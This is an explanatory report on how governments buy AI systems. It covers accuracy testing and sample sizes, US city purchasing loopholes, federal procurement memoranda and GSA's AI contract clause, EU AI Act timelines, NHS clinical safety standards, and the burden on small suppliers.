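A buyer may learn little even from an honestly reported accuracy score. Two suppliers can both report 90% accuracy when one got 45 of 50 answers right and the other got 900 of 1,000 right, but the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for the first and 2 for the second. Neither score indicates how well a system will answer the city's residents unless the test questions resembled the ones residents ask.

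The coalition's review mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete, so a supplier can pass with vague answers to all 23 questions. If a city awards points for the FactSheet, a supplier that reports a 12% error rate could lose to one that promises "high accuracy".

Testing the product may take less work than evaluators expect. A sample of about 385 questions from the city's own residents is enough to estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within 3 points, as with the army's detection rate. If a staff member takes three minutes to check each answer, checking them all takes about 19 hours. For the benefits software, the city could rerun 1,000 old claims and compare the results with new judgments by experienced caseworkers, since some of the original decisions were wrong.

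Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that cities use FactSheets to start a conversation and rely on audits, pilots or tests for the technical judgement. The forms are fairly good for this, since a city can use a clear account of a product's intended use to decide which uses need testing. If a supplier writes that it controls bias through human review, the city can ask who reviews what, and how often reviewers change the result.

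It also helps to ask suppliers for a specific measure, because they then have to answer with a number. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools to report the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the benefits software approved 40% of claims from one group and 30% from another, the ratio would be 0.75. But the ratio could be 1 even if the software wrongly rejected a tenth of eligible people in every group, so the city also needs to know the rate of wrong rejections.

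Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, propose turning general principles into three kinds of clause: mandatory requirements, evaluation criteria and acceptance conditions. They have not tested the method on real purchases. To ensure human oversight, a city buying software that recommends decisions on claims could require that caseworkers can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the caseworker's decision. It could award points for how clearly the software explains its recommendations. Before accepting the software, it could have caseworkers process 200 claims under normal time pressure, 20 of them with a deliberately wrong recommendation. If they override only five of those 20, the ability to override gives little protection.

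### Purchases that escape review

A city may never apply even excellent criteria, because staff can get AI without a formal purchase. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 and read the cities' procurement handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where available. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves, so they depended on suppliers.

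Cities buy AI under rules written decades ago for goods of every kind. Those rules usually reserve close scrutiny for expensive purchases, so employees can acquire a tool without the checks a larger contract would go through if it is free, falls below a cost threshold, or is paid for with a purchasing card. This made sense when inexpensive purchases could do little damage, but an inexpensive AI tool can do more.

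An AI system's price is a poor guide to the harm it could do. Suppose a city reviews only purchases above $25,000. An employee subscribes to a $4,000 tool that summarises 20,000 housing applications a year and omits an important fact from 1 in 200. Nobody reviews the tool, although its omissions affect about 100 applicants a year. Meanwhile, the city spends weeks examining a $200,000 system for scheduling street sweepers. The city could instead require review of any tool that influences decisions about people, whatever its price, and let staff buy low-risk tools without review.

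Johnson and colleagues recruited cities through personal contacts, and their sample leans towards large ones, so they cannot say how many tools escape review across the country. Some of the cities had already added questions about AI to their reviews. The researchers also found that employees struggled to get more information and better terms from suppliers. This is even harder when the product is free, because there is nothing to negotiate.

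### Federal rules on documents and neutrality

American federal agencies have more bargaining power than cities, and four sets of rules now tell them how to use it.

| Rule | What the supplier must show | Who checks | What stays unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22, April 2025 | Enough information for the agency to evaluate and monitor the system | The buying agency | Wrong decisions about people, unless the agency chooses to count them |
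| M-26-04, December 2025 | That a language model meets two "unbiased AI" principles | The buying agency, with reports from users | How often errors harm anyone |
| Pentagon templates, October 2026 | Documents on the model and its permitted uses, and a way to report bad outputs | Acquisition officials | Error rates on the buyer's own tasks, unless officials ask for them |
| General Services Administration clause, in effect since October 2026 | Reasonable efforts at accuracy, and notice of changes and incidents | The contracting officer, who may order automated tests | Any system that is not built around a language model |

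The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. Software that helps decide who gets federal benefits would normally count as high-impact. Agencies need the supplier's cooperation for this testing and monitoring, and a companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, directs them to secure it in the contract. Agencies still have a lot of discretion, because neither memorandum sets a common limit on wrongly rejected applications and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the testing requirement.

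M-26-04 applies President Trump's order against "woke AI" to purchases of large language models. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, its two principles are "truth-seeking", which means prioritising factual accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality", which means not manipulating answers in favour of an ideological position. Agencies had to update their procedures by 11 March 2026 and give users a way to report violations.

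Truth-seeking overlaps with performance, since a model that invents benefit rules fails on both. Neutrality is harder to measure because people disagree about which answers are neutral, and the Pentagon's "model objectivity" order raises a similar difficulty. A neutral chatbot can also give the wrong income limit for housing benefit. User reports will catch few such mistakes, because a family that trusts the wrong figure may never apply.

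The Pentagon's templates turn M-26-04 into contract language. Suppliers may have to provide an acceptable-use policy, documentation of the model, resources for users and a way to report outputs. For riskier uses, officials can also ask about training, evaluations and safeguards. A supplier has 15 business days to respond to the department's written notice of an apparent violation. A chatbot that answers 2,000 questions each working day would answer another 30,000 in that time, so the department needs the right to suspend a dangerous model sooner.

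Each part of the department may adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of the purchase. A programme can therefore require evaluations for a tool that advises commanders and skip them for one that drafts meeting notes, but an office short of time can also ask for the minimum on every purchase.

### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) announced in August 2025 that agencies could buy Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT through one of its schedules. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* quotes a senior official as saying that GSA was looking for truthfulness, accuracy, transparency and freedom from ideological bias. He didn't mention harm to the people agencies serve.

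GSA then spent most of 2026 drafting a standard AI clause. The 17 June draft would have applied its duties to the entire supply chain, including developers and operators with no direct contract with the government (Holland & Knight, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors*, 2026). Objections from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others concerned the "unbiased AI" wording and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

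GSA issued a softer version of the clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", an authorised departure from GSA's own regulations, and will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come. New GSA solicitations must now follow the deviation, and contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts.

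The clause applies only if a language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of it. It would cover a chatbot that explains benefit rules but probably not a statistical model that scores benefit claims, although the statistical model could do more harm.

The June draft required suppliers to make sure that their model was truthful and neutral. The final clause requires them to use "reasonable efforts" to make it prioritise accuracy and objectivity, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes. A supplier that makes reasonable efforts therefore complies even if its model is inaccurate. To find out how accurate the model is, the government has to use its separate right under the clause to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors. It can also suspend the model at any time.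 GSA's USAi platform and its agreement with NIST could supply the tests, but the clause does not require agencies to run any.

The clause is stronger on changes to the model. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), it requires suppliers to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a language model, and to report a material violation or an incident that affects government data within 72 hours. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* also reports a seven-day deadline for disclosing a material change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers worse.

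A supplier can report a decline only if it has noticed one. Suppose an update lowers a chatbot's accuracy from 92% to 89%. If the supplier tests each version on a different set of 200 questions, it has about a 17% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance, it needs about 1,500 questions per version. The wording doesn't specify how large a decline must be or how much a supplier must test, so a supplier that tests little will have little to report. The agency can fix this by specifying the test and its frequency in its own contract.

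The clause also requires human oversight and a record of intermediate steps, such as which documents the system retrieved before it answered. Suppliers must provide a summary of the recorded steps but need not explain the model's internal reasoning. The summary may be enough for a caseworker to see that a chatbot relied on last year's rules.

Suppliers must vet subcontractors that handle government data, and they can show this with signed statements or existing audits and certificates. Many of these certificates cover security, so they don't show that a model gives correct answers. Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) reports that some earlier critics of the clause were relieved when it came out but still worried about how it would work in practice.

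### What European law could supply, and when

The EU AI Act could give buyers evidence that American cities have to ask for. It classes AI as "high-risk" when it is used for listed sensitive purposes, such as decisions on public benefits, hiring and access to education, or as a safety component in certain regulated products. The Act doesn't cover purely military systems. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

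The instructions for use are the most useful part for a buyer because they must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and the foreseeable circumstances that could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. A supplier that left out its performance results, as 21 of the 39 did in the FactSheet study, would break the law. Kuehnert and colleagues consider it an open question whether a legal duty will make disclosures more informative. Suppliers of benefits software, and of systems for most other uses on the list, assess their own compliance without an outside examiner. The Act sets no minimum accuracy for housing benefit systems.

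Buyers will have to wait for this evidence because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start applying that August. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A city that signs a four-year contract in December 2026 therefore cannot rely on these duties in the first year. It may have to wait longer, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. As first adopted, the Act required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030.

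In the meantime, a buyer can write the same duties into its contract. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission drafted model clauses for this purpose and updated them in March 2025. One version, for high-risk systems, closely follows the Act's requirements. A lighter version is for other AI that could still affect people. The clauses are voluntary.

The clauses make a supplier answerable to its customer as well as to regulators. Under the Act, the full technical documentation is mainly for the authorities, but the high-risk clauses also entitle the buyer to it and let the buyer audit the supplier's compliance. The clauses leave matters such as price and liability to the parties, and they leave the required level of accuracy blank. For the benefits software, the city could write "at most 1 in 100 eligible claims receives a recommendation to reject, in each language group",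 and make payment depend on a test.

### Clinical safety cases in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two mandatory standards that require safety cases for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 to the hospital or other organisation that uses the product. Each organisation must keep a log of hazards, write a report arguing that the remaining risks are acceptable, and appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician with suitable training.

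The two cases cover different parts of the same danger. Suppose a hospital buys an AI scribe that listens to consultations and drafts the medical notes. The manufacturer would examine how often the scribe leaves out a drug allergy, as part of its work under DCB0129, and the hospital would examine under DCB0160 whether a doctor with ten minutes per patient reads the draft carefully enough to notice the omission. The army and its supplier would divide their assurance case in much the same way.

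NHS buyers commonly ask for the manufacturer's safety case through a standard questionnaire, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, and products must pass its clinical safety section to proceed. Local staff have to judge whether the safety case is sound, because no central body approves every case before use.

Compliance has been a particular problem with AI scribes. NHS England published guidance in April 2025 telling organisations to apply both standards to these tools, and in June it warned that clinicians were widely using ones that did not meet its requirements. The requirement had existed for years, so the problem was that clinicians could start using a cheap or free tool without going through procurement, as in the American cities. The warning does not show what share of tools lacked a safety case or whether patients were harmed.

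The standards suit AI in some respects. They require someone to list hazards before patients are exposed to them, and they cover staff behaviour as well as software. They fit less well where the risk depends on how often a rare error occurs. Both predate the spread of language models, and neither prescribes a sample size for testing one. Safety teams usually rate each hazard for severity and likelihood. A clinician can often judge from experience how likely an ordinary software fault is, but has little experience to draw on with a new AI scribe.

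Suppose the scribe omits an allergy from 1 note in 2,000, and the hospital checks 600 notes in a pilot. The hospital has a 74% chance of finding no omissions and may then rate the hazard as very unlikely. Over 300,000 consultations a year, the scribe would make 150 omissions, and if doctors caught nine in ten, 15 would reach the medical record. By the rule of three, the hospital would have to check about 6,000 notes without finding an omission to show that the rate is below 1 in 2,000. Several hospitals could share that work if they used the same version of the scribe in similar clinics.

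Both standards expect organisations to review their safety cases when a product changes, including when its language model changes, but the hospital can do so only if it is told about the change. An NHS contract for an AI scribe therefore needs to require notice of changes, similar to the 30 days' notice in GSA's clause. GSA's clause would be better if it also required something like the hospital's safety case.

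### A standard for the purchasing process

IEEE 3119-2025, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, guides public bodies through the purchasing process, from defining the problem and planning to inviting bids, evaluating the products and managing the contract. An agency that followed it would have to ask whether it needs AI before comparing suppliers, which might have prevented a few purchases that cities later regretted.

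The standard doesn't set an acceptable error rate for any product, so two cities could follow it and still require very different levels of safety. Kuehnert and colleagues place it among the reforms that rely on structured documentation and disclosure. A small city may find it useful as a list of decisions to make and people to involve, but the city still needs someone who can tell a good test result from a bad one.

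### The cost to small suppliers

A large company can spread the cost of safety documents over thousands of customers, but a firm with ten employees may have only three customers. Suppose a small supplier has a one-in-four chance of winning a $200,000 city contract that would bring a profit of $20,000. Its expected profit is $5,000 before the cost of the documents, so it will not bid if they cost $8,000 to prepare. The city may then receive bids only from large companies, with higher prices and perhaps worse products.

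Contractors have raised this objection to both new sets of American rules. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, complained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the June draft departed from commercial practice and did not make clear when it applied. Lyskawa (2026) reports concern that the broad language of the Pentagon's guidance could deter smaller companies and that officials could apply it unevenly. Inconsistency is especially expensive for a small firm, which may have to prepare a different file for each office. A small firm that builds on someone else's model is also responsible for duties it cannot fulfil alone, such as giving notice before the model changes.

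GSA addressed some of these complaints. Subcontractors now take on the clause's duties only if they handle government data. If GSA ends an order because of the supplier's fault, the supplier is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of that order's value. These changes reduce the burden on suppliers while keeping the notice that agencies need. The wider use of "reasonable efforts" also helps small firms, but it gives agencies less assurance.

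A common form also reduces the cost. If the $8,000 file serves ten bids, it costs $800 per bid, and the small supplier has a reason to compete again. This is one of the best arguments for the GovAI FactSheet, even though it has worked poorly as evidence. The saving is smaller for a safety case, because part of the case depends on where and how the customer will use the product.

Several suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they welcomed closer evaluation as a way to stand out, and one saw the FactSheet as useful exposure for small companies. But the study covered only suppliers that had joined the coalition, so it left out any that had looked at the form and given up.

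A buyer can also pay for testing, the most expensive part of the assessment. If a city pays to test every shortlisted product on the same 1,000 old benefit claims, a small supplier needs to provide only its software and a short description of the software's limits. A good result can make up for the supplier's lack of a famous name or a long list of customers. The city can ask for much less from suppliers of tools that don't affect anyone's rights or health. It should not buy software that recommends rejecting people's housing benefit if neither the city nor the supplier can afford to find out how often the software is wrong.
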